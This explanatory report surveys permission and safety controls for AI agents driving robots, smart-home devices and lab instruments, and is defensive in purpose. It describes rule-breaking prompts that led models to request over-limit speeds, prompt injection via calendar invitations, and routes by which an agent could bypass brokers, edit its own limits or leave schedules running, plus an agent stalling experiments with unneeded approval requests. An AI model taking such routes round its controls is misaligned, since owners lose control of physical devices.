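Actions need the most care from a broker. ROS 2 builds each action from three services and two topics (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026, *ROSMonitoring in Action*). Blocking an action's progress reports keeps the agent from seeing them but doesn't stop the robot. To stop a robot that has already accepted a goal, the broker has to send a cancellation with that goal's identifier.

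ROS MCP Server is a general bridge that lets an agent publish and subscribe to a robot's ROS topics, call its services and actions, and change its parameters. It also helps the model discover which channels a robot has. In one of the project's demonstrations, Claude had only the technicians' manuals for an industrial robot. It worked out the robot's custom message types, tested the gripper and reported the cause of a fault.

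Direct access to an unfamiliar circuit board has the same benefit and the same risk. Using the bridge is close to granting an agent device-level access to a whole robot, and the page for its September 2026 release still lists permissions as a feature contributors could add.

The bridge relies on rosbridge, a program that relays ROS messages over a network. rosbridge can filter topics, services and parameters by name, but ROS Index's *rosbridge_server* lists the filters as empty by default, and an empty filter means no check, according to ROS's change log. The rosbridge developers also removed an old login feature from the ROS 2 version because few people used it. A default installation therefore seems to accept any message from any program that can reach its network port.

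### What SROS2 can restrict

ROS 2 has a security layer called SROS2, which is off by default. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the layer is off, any program can join the robot's network without proving its identity. When the layer is on, each program needs a certificate from an authority that the robot's owner controls, and a signed file lists what the program may do.

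*ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes rules that each allow or deny a program one kind of operation on a named channel: publishing or subscribing to a topic, requesting or answering a service, or calling or executing an action. SROS2 denies anything the policy file doesn't mention, and a denial overrides any permission that overlaps it. In ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, a sample program is allowed to publish on a topic called `chatter`, and it fails to start when someone redirects it to another topic.

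The owner could prevent an agent from bypassing a broker by letting only the broker and the navigation software publish on `/cmd_vel`. If the agent also had a shell, a speed command it sent from there would fail unless it could read the other programs' keys.

SROS2's access rules don't restrict what a message contains, so a program that may publish on `/cmd_vel` can request a speed of 0.1 metres per second or 10. SROS2 also identifies programs, not the agents behind them. If one agent should only view the camera and another should drive, a bridge that serves both needs both permissions and has to keep the agents apart itself. An agent that tricked the bridge into using the other agent's permission would make it a confused deputy.

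Wildcards can widen access by accident. White and Fazzari warn that a pattern meant for topics and services whose names begin with `/foo` might also cover actions with the same prefix.

Withdrawing access can also be slow. The permissions in ROS 2's sample file last for ten years. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that in 2022 researchers found three design flaws in SROS2 that let a program keep access it should have lost.

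### ROSClaw's check on speed

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on values. It is a plug-in for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and gives the model eight tools: publish to a topic, read a topic, call a service, send an action goal, read a parameter, set a parameter, list the available channels and fetch a camera image.

Before each tool call, a validator compares the request with a safety policy and either allows or blocks it. A blocked request returns a reason so that the model can try something else. The log includes blocked requests. For every speed command that an agent publishes through ROSClaw, the validator guarantees that

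‖v‖ ≤ v_max and |ω| ≤ ω_max

where v is the robot's velocity and ω is how fast it turns. On the small wheeled robot in the main tests, a TurtleBot3, the limits were 1 metre per second and 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second.

The policy also lists the channels an agent may use. On the TurtleBot3, agents could publish speed commands, read the sensors and send destinations to Nav2, a navigation package for ROS 2. They could list other channels but not use them, and the policy blocked all service calls and parameter changes.

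Cardenas and colleagues tested four models on the TurtleBot3, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1. Of the 40 tasks, 20 had a definite result, such as moving forward one metre or patrolling three points. Ten were open-ended, such as "Do a little dance", and ten were attempts to make the model break the limits, for instance by telling it to ignore safety rules. Each model tried every task ten times on the TurtleBot3.

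| Model | Definite tasks completed, TurtleBot3 | Definite tasks completed, G1 | Rule-breaking prompts that led to a blocked call, TurtleBot3 | Median excessive speed requested, TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 76.5% | 14% | 1.28 times the limit |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 73.0% | 9% | 1.22 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 68.0% | 31% | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 54.0% | 43% | 1.57 times |

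The G1 figures cover only the ten definite tasks that suited it. Newer models have since replaced these four, and Cardenas and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration of their method. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 on the rule-breaking prompts could be due to chance.

Telling the model the limits led to fewer blocked calls, even though the validator enforced them either way. When the limits were hidden, the share of rule-breaking prompts that led GPT-5.2 to make a blocked call rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, an earlier framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%. Some models also kept repeating a blocked command unchanged. This accounted for 19% of failures overall and 31% of Llama's, and ROSClaw doesn't yet have a way to stop it.

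ROSClaw intercepted every out-of-policy action in these tests, but Cardenas and colleagues counted an action as out of policy only when the validator blocked it. A dangerous action that the validator allowed wouldn't appear in the count.

### What the speed guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only speed commands that the agent publishes directly. A request to Nav2 contains a destination, and Nav2 chooses the speed from its own settings. ROSClaw checks that the agent may use Nav2 and logs the request. If someone sets Nav2's maximum to 2 metres per second, the robot could travel at twice ROSClaw's limit without breaking the guarantee. The operator therefore has to set the limit in both places and keep the agent from changing Nav2's parameters. A limit in the motor controller would be safer, because commands from both routes reach it.

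A permitted speed can also be dangerous in the wrong place. The robot dog that nearly hit a table in Anthropic's Project Fetch was following a command to walk at one metre per second, which ROSClaw's TurtleBot3 limit would have allowed. Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding collisions takes additional layers, and they offer an optional guard that uses a laser scanner to block forward motion within 0.35 metres of an obstacle. But if the guard checks only when a command arrives, a robot half a metre from a wall passes the check and, at one metre per second, hits the wall half a second later. The model would respond too late to stop it, because its responses took an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds each.

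Other dangers come from combining commands that are harmless separately. Paltrinieri and Ferrando simulated a wheeled robot with an arm, where Nav2 drove the base and a separate package moved the arm. Neither package had full information about what the other was doing. Their monitor sat between the two and enforced three rules:

1. The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
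2. The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
3. The gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot picked up a box and set off for a point five metres away. When it had travelled two metres, the test program sent a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with the monitor running, the gripper stayed closed and the robot carried on to its destination.

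These rules still seem to leave a gap. Suppose the arm accepts a request to unfold, and a request to drive arrives a fraction of a second later. The arm is still folded, so the first rule allows the robot to set off, and the other two apply only to requests that arrive while it is driving. The robot would then drive with its arm unfolding. A fourth rule, against setting off while an arm movement is in progress, would fix this. But someone has to think of each combination, and a robot with ten operations has 45 pairs to consider, even if their order is ignored.

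In a separate speed test, the monitor added roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds to each action. This delay hardly matters when a robot drives across a room, but it made the very short jobs in the test take about six and a half times as long.

### SafeGate checks the command itself

These checks apply after a model has turned someone's words into robot commands. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, start with the words. Their system, SafeGate, works in four steps before the robot has a plan:

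1. A language model receives the command and descriptions of the room, the robot and the person it is serving. It lists possible hazards, including dangers that would remain after the task, and any important information that is missing.
2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written, based on an international safety standard for personal care robots.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens. SafeGate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks the user if critical information is missing, and asks for a new template if a hazard doesn't match any existing one. Otherwise it approves the command.
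4. For an approved command, SafeGate combines the matching templates into a contract.

The contract has three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot immediately. If the task is to bring someone hot coffee, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright, a guard that the recipient is sitting down before the robot hands it over, and an abort condition that a child comes within half a metre. SafeGate checks the planned steps against the contract before the robot moves, then checks again as the robot works. After a violation it blocks all further actions, so the planning software can't override the stop.

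Obi and colleagues compared the first three steps against two language models working alone and against two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check for violations of safety constraints. Their benchmark has 230 commands, but the published rates fit a total of 229.

| System | Safe commands approved (of 83) | Unsafe commands approved (of 100) | Ambiguous commands it asked about (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
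| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Can't ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Can't ask |

SafeGate rejected two harmless commands and asked about four, which makes it much more practical than GPT-4o alone, which rejected or asked about 40. But SafeGate also asked about far fewer of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right answer, so part of its advantage on harmless commands may come from asking less often in general. Obi and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 ambiguous commands it didn't ask about were approved and how many were rejected.

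Approving none of 100 unsafe commands is a good result, but a system that approves 3% of unsafe commands on average would also approve none in a test of this size about one time in twenty. Obi and colleagues created the benchmark and the first set of templates, so SafeGate might do worse on commands from other people.

The fixed rules always give the same decision for the same list of hazards, but a model generates that list. If the list omits a hazard and the model's output contains nothing else of concern, SafeGate approves the command.

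In a further test with 30 hazardous household scenarios in simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard approved 28. A system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. Because SafeGate never let a task begin, the simulation couldn't test whether its contracts work during a task.

Obi and colleagues tested the contracts in trials on a physical robot, but they describe the results only in words. They found the invariants useful as a safeguard and the templates effective at catching unsafe commands. They don't give the number of trials or failures, so it is unknown how reliably the contracts stop a robot in time.

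### Runtime assurance and safety filters

Control engineers faced a similar problem before language models, because they wanted to use controllers that were too complex to verify. Runtime assurance lets such a controller run while a simpler program monitors the robot and intervenes when necessary.

The best-known version is the Simplex design. It has a complex controller, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which the robot isn't touching anything. Let R be the states from which the simple controller can keep the robot in S from then on. When the robot is in state x and the complex controller proposes command u, the switch lets the command through only if

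Reach(x, u, Δt) ⊆ R

Here Δt is the time until the next check, and Reach is the set of states the robot could enter before then. If any of those states falls outside R, the simple controller takes over. The switch therefore happens while the robot can still recover.

For a wheeled robot heading towards a wall, the simple controller can just brake. If the robot is d metres away, moves at speed v and slows down at rate a, the switch lets it continue only if

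d − vΔt ≥ v² / 2a

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, loses 1 metre per second of speed each second when braking, and has a guard that checks its distance from a wall every 0.1 seconds. The guard has to trigger braking at least 0.6 metres from the wall, so a threshold of 0.35 metres would be too short. If a language model did the checking and took 2 seconds each time, the threshold would have to be at least 2.5 metres.

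Braking suits a wheeled robot, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over. Its simple controller therefore needs a different way to stop, as the simulated excavator's did.

A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of handing control to another program. A common method uses a function h(x) that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter chooses the command u that

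minimises ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where u_agent is the command the agent requested, ḣ is how fast h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. If the robot must stay 0.35 metres from a wall, then h = d − 0.35. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.35)

With α at 1 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second when it is 1.35 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.85 metres away, and it must stop at 0.35 metres. This version assumes the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavy robot, h must also account for the braking distance.

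Some bridges already use a cruder filter. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, for example, clamps speeds, so an excessive request is reduced to the highest permitted speed instead of causing an error. This avoids the repeated blocked commands seen in ROSClaw's tests, but it can mislead the agent. If an agent requests 2 metres per second for three seconds and the limit is 1 metre per second, it will expect the robot to have moved six metres when it has moved only three. A filter should therefore report the command it sent.

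Both methods depend on the sensors and on how people defined the danger. A laser scanner may miss a glass door, and a proof about braking no longer holds if the floor is wet.

### A safe movement can still do the wrong thing

One command in Obi and colleagues' work is "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". Suppose the fridge holds a bottle of water and a bottle of someone's medicine, and the robot takes the medicine to a child. The robot drives slowly, keeps well away from the furniture and opens its gripper only when it has stopped.

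SROS2 would allow this because every program uses its own channels. ROSClaw would approve the speed and the use of Nav2, and the robot wouldn't break any of the three rules for driving with an arm. A Simplex switch would not take over, and a filter would leave the commands unchanged. These checks use positions, speeds and channels, which don't depend on what is in the bottle.

This gap partly reflects what roboticists have usually meant by safety. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B et al., 2026) reports that earlier surveys mostly treated safety as operational reliability, such as carrying out tasks accurately and avoiding collisions.

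ROSClaw's open-ended tasks show how much a robot can get wrong while staying within its limits. When told to "Shake and bake", slang for getting a move on, Claude turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward, while GPT-5.2 moved it gently back and forth. Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama moved it forward for one second. Across all ten open-ended tasks, human judges gave a full pass to 72% of Claude's attempts and 38% of Llama's. In a task like dancing, it is easier to move the robot harmlessly than correctly, but a robot that carries medicine has to do its task both harmlessly and correctly.

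SafeGate comes closest to dealing with this because it considers the command's possible consequences. In an example from Obi and colleagues, it would ask about the command involving the bottle, since nobody has said what the bottle contains. It also checks for dangers that remain after the task, such as a box that the robot puts down gently in a hallway where someone could later trip over it.

However, SafeGate approves the command before the robot opens the fridge. Even if the user explains that they want the water, the robot's camera could still mistake the medicine for it. A guard that checks the bottle before the handover would fail too if it relied on the same camera and model.

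A more reliable guard would use separate evidence. In a hospital, the robot could scan the barcodes on the bottle and the patient's wristband, and an ordinary program could compare them with the prescription before the gripper opens. Few things in a home fridge have a label that identifies who should get them, so a home robot would probably have to show an adult a picture of the bottle and wait for a yes.

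## Interfaces for home and other connected devices

A home controller may operate a door lock, an oven and a smoke alarm while running third-party programs. Researchers studied what such programs could do years before language models could call tools.

### What SmartThings apps received

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined SmartThings, Samsung's smart home platform. Its apps ran in Samsung's cloud and reached devices through a hub in the house. Each app requested "capabilities", which on this platform were named groups of commands and readings. The lock capability, for example, included the lock and unlock commands and the lock's status.

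To find out how many apps received more than they used, the researchers downloaded the source code of 499. Samsung had documented only 66 of the platform's 93 commands, so they recovered the full list by creating 64 dummy devices, one per capability, and querying the platform about each. A program then listed every command and reading in each app's code, and two subtractions gave the excess:

Excess within capabilities = commands and readings requested − those used

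Excess capabilities = capabilities granted − capabilities used

The first was above zero for 276 apps (55%) and the second for 213 (43%), and an app could fall into both groups. The second figure is a lower bound because what an app gained depended on which device the user chose, and the researchers assumed devices with as few capabilities as possible.

The first excess came from capabilities that were too broad. An app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command but also received unlock. The second came from the way users granted access. They chose from a list of compatible devices on their phone, which didn't name the capabilities, and the app then received every capability of the chosen device, however few the developer had requested.

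To show the danger, Fernandes and colleagues built a battery monitor app that requested access only to battery levels. Once a user included a door lock among the devices to monitor, the app could read new door codes from the lock's messages and send them out by text message. In a survey of 22 SmartThings users, 20 would have let such an app monitor the lock, and only 3 thought it could send door codes to a remote server. The sample was small, but the respondents were enthusiasts, so other users probably wouldn't have done better.

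Some developers relied on the fault. The study found 68 apps that used functions they had never requested. One app played music when a door opened and also switched the speaker on, without having requested the switch function. If its developer had requested it, users would have seen the same device-selection screen twice.

By April 2016, SmartThings staff were checking apps for one of the attack methods, in which an app ran whatever command name it received over the internet. The company also said it was working to narrow apps' access. Samsung later retired these apps and the system they ran on, so the 2016 percentages describe a platform that no longer exists. Its newer scheme has separate permissions for reading a device and sending it commands, though a single permission still seems to cover both locking and unlocking.

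### Granting a function instead of a device

The design fault is easy to repeat with an agent. Suppose a homeowner wants an agent to warn them when a smart lock's batteries are low. If the narrowest permission they can grant covers the whole lock, the agent can also open the door. An attacker may then be able to open it without getting anyone to install a malicious app, by putting instructions in text that the agent reads. Calendar invitations containing such instructions got Gemini to open a window.

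To grant less than a device, the owner needs a description that divides it into parts. The Web of Things, a set of standards from the web standards body W3C, does this with a file called a Thing Description. It lists a device's properties (states that a program can read and sometimes set), its actions, and the events it reports. For the pump board, leaving out network addresses and login details, part of the file could look like this:

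```json
"properties": {
  "moisture": { "type": "number", "unit": "percent", "readOnly": true }
},
"actions": {
  "runPump": {
    "input": { "type": "integer", "unit": "seconds",
               "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5 },
    "safe": false, "idempotent": false
  }
},
"events": {
  "trayFull": { "data": { "type": "boolean" } }
}
```

Here `safe` means only that an action doesn't change anything, so it would be false for both locking and unlocking a door. The file can also require different login permissions for different items, which would let one agent read the moisture and another run the pump. But a Thing Description only describes the device, so if the firmware accepts 300 seconds, the maximum of 5 has no effect unless a broker in front of the board checks it.

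Matter puts the checks in the device. It groups functions into clusters, such as door lock, thermostat and power source, and each device stores an access list. An entry in the list names one or more controllers, a privilege, and optionally the clusters or parts of the device to which it applies. There are four main privileges, and each includes the ones above it in this table:

| Privilege | On a door lock | On a thermostat |
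|---|---|---|
| View | See whether the door is locked | Read the temperature |
| Operate | Lock and unlock | Change the target temperature |
| Manage | Change how soon the door locks itself again | Change the highest target anyone may set |
| Administer | Add door codes and change the access list | Change the access list |

This would have stopped the battery monitor, because a controller with View on the power source cluster alone can read the battery level but can't operate the lock or see its codes. In the thermostat column, a controller that can change the target temperature can't raise the limit on it. Controllers also have to send lock and unlock commands with a time limit, so the lock rejects a command that someone intercepts and holds past that limit.

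Matter's access control list applies to controllers, though, and an agent usually isn't one. The hub that sets up a lock normally receives the Administer privilege. If an agent sends its requests through that hub, they reach the lock as the hub's own, so the hub has to keep the agent within narrower limits. Matter may also be awkward for a home-made board. Yang, who designed the Device Context Protocol as an alternative, argues that Matter assumes a closed list of device types and that custom devices remain difficult.

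### What Home Assistant lets an agent see

Home Assistant, a popular open-source hub, divides devices into entities, each of which represents one sensor or function, so a lock's battery level can be a separate entity from its bolt. The owner chooses which entities to expose to voice assistants, and can avoid the second SmartThings fault by exposing the battery level but not the bolt.

AI programs can connect through an MCP server. In 2025, Home Assistant said this server gave them access to the hub's voice-assistant functions, limited to exposed entities. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the server now has two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" reads and controls exposed entities. The other, "Home Assistant", can read every entity, log and history, and perform any action, but only for an administrator.

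A new installation offers both sets at its main address and requires an administrator's account there. An owner who hides the front door from voice assistants and then connects an agent with these defaults therefore still gives that agent access to the door. Installations from before the change keep the sets their owners selected.

The owner can narrow this in three ways. They can offer only Device control, which again limits the agent to the exposed entities. They can turn on a read-only option, which removes the tools that change anything. Or they can give the agent a separate address that offers only Device control and doesn't need an administrator. The read-only option doesn't apply to separate addresses, so an agent that should only monitor devices needs the main one. That agent should also log in with an ordinary account, because an administrator's login could give it access to the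 broader tools at another address.

None of these settings limits the values an agent can set, so an agent allowed to control an exposed heater can choose any temperature the heater accepts, unless the owner adds a limit elsewhere. Claude asks the user before each tool call by default, but the user can turn that off for individual tools. If the AI program runs in the cloud, the owner also has to make Home Assistant reachable from the internet.

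Hiding an entity from an agent may not stop the agent from controlling it, because an automation may link it to an entity the agent can use. The sample app in the SmartThings study unlocked a door whenever someone turned on a particular switch. If a similar rule runs in Home Assistant, an agent with permission to use only the switch can also unlock the door. Before exposing a switch, the owner should check which automations respond to it.

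### What RainMaker's server lets an agent change

Espressif's *ESP RainMaker MCP Server* lists 13 tools, including ones that show the user's devices, read or change their settings, manage schedules and arrange devices into rooms. The server works under the user's login, using access tokens that RainMaker's command-line program has stored on the computer, so the agent can act on every device in the account. The server has no equivalent of the exposed list to restrict this access.

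The broadest tool, `set_params`, takes a device's identifier and a set of values, such as `{"Pump": {"Power": true}}` for a pump board connected to RainMaker. It also accepts several identifiers and applies the same values to all those devices, according to Espressif's *set_params*. One mistaken call could therefore switch on every heater in the house.

Espressif's instructions don't mention a way to limit the server to certain devices or values. An agent program could block `set_params` and `set_schedule` and leave the reading tools available, but then the agent couldn't control anything, including the lights. RainMaker lets users share individual devices, so it is probably better to create a second account for the agent and share the lights with it but not the pump. Sharing still grants access to a whole device, so any limit on how long the pump runs would have to be in its firmware.

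Schedules add another risk because they outlast the agent's session. Shah gives the example of asking an agent to turn on a heater at 6 a.m. on weekdays. If the owner later disconnects the agent or logs out, that schedule will normally keep running. A schedule can also turn the pump on without turning it off, which would flood the desk unless the firmware has a timer. An owner who withdraws an agent's access to RainMaker should therefore also check for schedules the agent has left behind.

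Other projects, such as Animus, avoid the cloud account by running the MCP server on the board itself. Solnera's *Hardware Meets AI* offers this over Bluetooth.

### What IoT-MCP measured

*IoT-MCP* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Duke University, reports some of the few published measurements of agents using small connected devices. Its system splits the work into three parts. A computer runs the model and a set of MCP servers, one for each sensor. A connection server, on the same computer or in the cloud, gives each request a unique identifier and passes it to the microcontroller, which reads the sensor and replies with the result and the time.

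They tested 22 kinds of sensor and six microcontrollers from different families. Their benchmark has 114 basic tasks, such as asking for the current temperature, and 1,140 harder versions that a language model generated. Most tests used an ESP32-S3 over Wi-Fi, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic tasks completed, with ten attempts at each | 100% |
| Harder tasks completed | 99% |
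| Average response time | 205 milliseconds |
| Average peak memory on the microcontroller | 74 KB |
| Average memory while idle | 51 KB |

The connection server accounted for 30% to 75% of the response time. Keeping a network connection open used most of the memory, so adding more sensor tools should use little extra memory. Results for other models are less clear. Yang and colleagues write that success rates decreased "by approximately 77%" for DeepSeek V3 and 84% for GPT-4.1, but they also call the change modest, so they probably mean that the rates fell to those figures.

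All 22 devices in the published list are sensors or manual inputs such as buttons, so a wrong call couldn't move or heat anything. One of the harder tasks is "I feel so hot, do you have any ideas?" The agent only has to read the temperature. In a home with a controllable heater, it would also have to decide whether the remark was permission to turn the heater down.

The benchmark covers success, delay, memory, different models, simultaneous requests, difficult wording and recovery from lost connections. It doesn't test whether the system refuses a request from the wrong agent, an out-of-range value or an injected instruction. Yang, who designed the Device Context Protocol, points out that the paper doesn't address authentication or limits on what the model may call. The 100% success rate therefore shows that an agent can use the sensors, without showing whether anything would stop it from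 misusing a motor.

The connection server holds requests while a device is briefly disconnected. This works well for sensors, because a temperature reading that arrives a minute late does little harm, but it could cause trouble with a pump. A pump command would need an expiry time, as it would in a broker's queue.

### Comparing the systems

In this table, "none described" means that the sources discussed here don't mention the feature.

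| System | Smallest unit an owner can grant | Value limits | Expiry | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartThings in 2015 | One device with all its functions | None described | None described | None described |
| Web of Things | One property, action or event, if the device or a broker enforces it | Can be declared, but something else must enforce them | Depends on the login method | Left to the device or broker |
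| Matter | One privilege on one cluster in one part of a device | Some, set for the device and not for each controller | None for an access entry, though some commands have a time limit | Changes to the access list, and operations on some devices such as locks |
| Home Assistant's MCP server | One entity, with Device control only | None described | None described | A history of device states |
| RainMaker's MCP server | A whole account, or one device through a second account | None described | None described | None described |
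| IoT-MCP | One sensor's server | None described | None described | Stored readings with times and identifiers |

Matter has the most fine-grained permissions of these interfaces, but an agent benefits from them only if it has its own entry in the device's access list. For an agent that goes through a hub, Home Assistant with only Device control is the most useful of these options. This setup still needs a broker or firmware to limit values and make the agent's access expire.

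### When one direction is riskier

Systems that have separate permissions for a lock and its battery still usually treat locking and unlocking as one permission. Matter puts both under Operate, and Home Assistant exposes the bolt as a single entity. Fernandes and colleagues recommended grouping commands by risk instead. In their example, switching an oven off at the wrong time ruins a meal, but switching it on could start a fire.

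Turning a device off can do more harm than turning it on, as with a burglar alarm or a freezer. Locking a door is usually safer than unlocking it, but it can lock out someone who lives there. So someone who knows the home has to classify each command by risk.

A smart lock's description affects how easily its owner can let an agent lock a door but not unlock it. If the Thing Description has separate `lock` and `unlock` actions, the owner can grant only `lock`. If it has one writable property called `locked`, permission to set it covers both locking and unlocking, so a broker has to check the value. A "toggle" command is worse because its effect depends on the present state, so resending it would unlock a door that has just locked.

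Home Assistant owners can work around the single permission by writing a script that only locks the door, then exposing the script and hiding the lock. An agent could then lock the door at night but not unlock it. If it also needs to unlock the door for a delivery, a broker could offer unlocking as a separate operation that requires the owner's approval each time and locks the door again after a minute.

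## Interfaces for laboratories and factories

A laboratory's instruments usually come from several manufacturers, and each instrument has its own control program. Anthropic estimates that getting them to work together takes weeks or months. An agent could do much of that work, but it would then control machines that can ruin a rare sample or collide with each other.

### How the Model Hardware Standard describes a device

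Anthropic opened its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, as a research preview. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. Arco Bast, a scientist there, had put the state of a whole microscope rig into shared memory, where any program on the computer could read it.

Each device needs a driver, a program that translates between the computer and the hardware. The driver has two kinds of simple commands, reads and writes, and it announces the device in a common format so agents can find it over the network. The owner describes the device with tags in ordinary language, and the driver uses them to generate a reference file that includes the safety limits it will enforce. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* explains that the maker of a heavy robot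 arm could set limits on the arm's speed or angles this way.

Read commands aren't always safe. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory* points out that a measurement can use up material or expose a specimen. If reading an image from a microscope switches on its laser, an agent with read-only access could bleach the sample by requesting too many images.

Anthropic plans to make the standard open source but declined to give a date, according to a syndicated story in NDTV Profit. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* found no official repository on 29 August, and there seems to have been no release by early October. Outsiders therefore can't check how the limits work and must rely on descriptions from Anthropic and its partners.

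### Three routes to the same instrument

An agent can reach an MHS device through MCP, the command line or code files. Through MCP, the model calls a tool for each step. On the command line, it types a command to read or set a value. With code files, it writes a program that chains many driver commands and runs without the model. Anthropic recommends code files for long jobs and for work that has to go faster than a model can reason.

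The same limits should apply to all three routes if the driver checks every value. Anthropic's description of code files as chains of driver commands suggests that it does. QuEra, a quantum computing company that took part in the preview, writes in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". But Anthropic doesn't state that the limits are the same on all three routes, and if some of the checks were in the MCP server, a script could skip them. *Robots working together*, from Strands Agents, the Amazon project that is adding MHS support to its robot software, describes agents as operating within a device's limits "by default", which leaves open whether the limits can be turned off, and by whom.

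A driver can check only the requests that pass through it. noze describes how Carnegie Mellon University connected three instruments in its trial. A scheduling program moves the robot arm when a job file appears in a folder. The liquid handler takes commands from Windows scripts, and the plate reader has only an on-screen interface. On a set-up like this, an agent with an unrestricted command line might save a job file directly to the folder, and the arm would move without the driver checking the request.

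A command line may also let the agent change the limits. The driver generates its reference file from the tags, so an agent that can edit the tags may be able to raise the maximum temperature. Once someone has checked the numbers, the laboratory should store the approved version where the agent can't edit it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain who may use which command, such as whether one agent could have permission to read data from a plate reader and another to run it. It also doesn't explain how long a permission lasts or what happens when two agents write to the same device.

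### What the partners reported

The trial results come from Anthropic, which developed both MHS and Claude, and from partners with early access. No independent group seems to have repeated them. Most of the results concern speed and convenience, and only a few concern safety.

QuEra's quantum computers need lasers that hold an exact frequency. When vibration or a temperature change shifts a laser off that frequency, an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. QuEra gave Claude access to a test laser through MHS, and Claude tested recovery methods on it, often overnight. Claude produced an ordinary program that recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest.

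The baseline is less certain. According to noze's summary of the case study Anthropic published, QuEra's earlier hand-written program succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. QuEra's own article doesn't include those figures, and it gives the time spent writing the old program as two to three weeks, not the several months given in the case study. Comparing 58% with 99.3% is fair only if both programs faced a similar mix of faults.

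No model was running during the trials that produced the 99.3% figure, so it doesn't measure how safely an agent controls a laser. In a more informative second experiment, Claude tried about 12,500 combinations of twelve settings on the live laser to make it steadier. The system reversed any change that made the laser lose its lock, and no change made it jump to a wrong frequency. With the settings Claude chose, the laser held for about 19 hours without a failure. QuEra would have expected about 30 failures in that time at the earlier rate of 1.6 an hour.

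Claude also often stopped to ask for approval before a step it considered slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night for an answer. QuEra preferred this to too little caution, but a laboratory that wants experiments to run overnight has to decide in advance which steps can proceed without a person's approval.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote the drivers and connected the instruments in about eight hours, a job that usually takes a manufacturer several weeks. They then deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved.

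This is useful evidence, but six tests are very few. A system that missed 39% of such faults would still pass all six about one time in twenty. The tests also covered only equipment that wasn't ready, not forbidden commands, out-of-range values or instructions planted by an attacker.

A trial at Genentech shows what can go wrong when every command is allowed. Claude was working out how fast a liquid handler should draw up water and a thick protein solution, and the company's experts considered its answers reasonable. But when bubbles in the protein solution caused errors, Claude mistook the foaming for a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Once the researchers explained the problem, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run.

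A limit on the pipette's speed wouldn't have prevented this, because the retries could all have been below that limit. A broker could instead allow one retry per well and then require a clean well or a person's help.

| Partner | Evidence about productivity | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra | The laser recovers in seconds instead of minutes | No jumps to a wrong frequency in about 12,500 settings tried, and no false report of success in 700 trials |
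| Carnegie Mellon | Integration in about eight hours, and experiments about three times faster | Six of six equipment faults blocked |
| Genentech | Reasonable pipetting speeds found | No tests of the limits in the published summaries, and one error that retries made worse |

### Permission to change an experiment

After the fault tests, Carnegie Mellon's agent measured how a dye's effect changed with its concentration. The first plate gave a poor curve because the strongest samples were too concentrated for the plate reader. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. It then accepted the result without human input.

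The researchers had designed the system to do this, and an expert might well have made the same choice. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory* argues that the agent used three separate kinds of authority: to judge whether a measurement was good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the experiment. A mistake with dye wastes a plate. If the samples came from a patient and couldn't be replaced, the laboratory might let the agent judge the measurement but require approval before it used another plate or changed the experiment.

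The University of Washington set a different limit on its agent, which monitors a reaction that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop it. Both laboratories used MHS, so the standard doesn't determine how much an agent may decide. The driver's limits protect the instruments, and each laboratory has to set its own rules for the samples and the experiment.

### Fastly's checks on the way to the device

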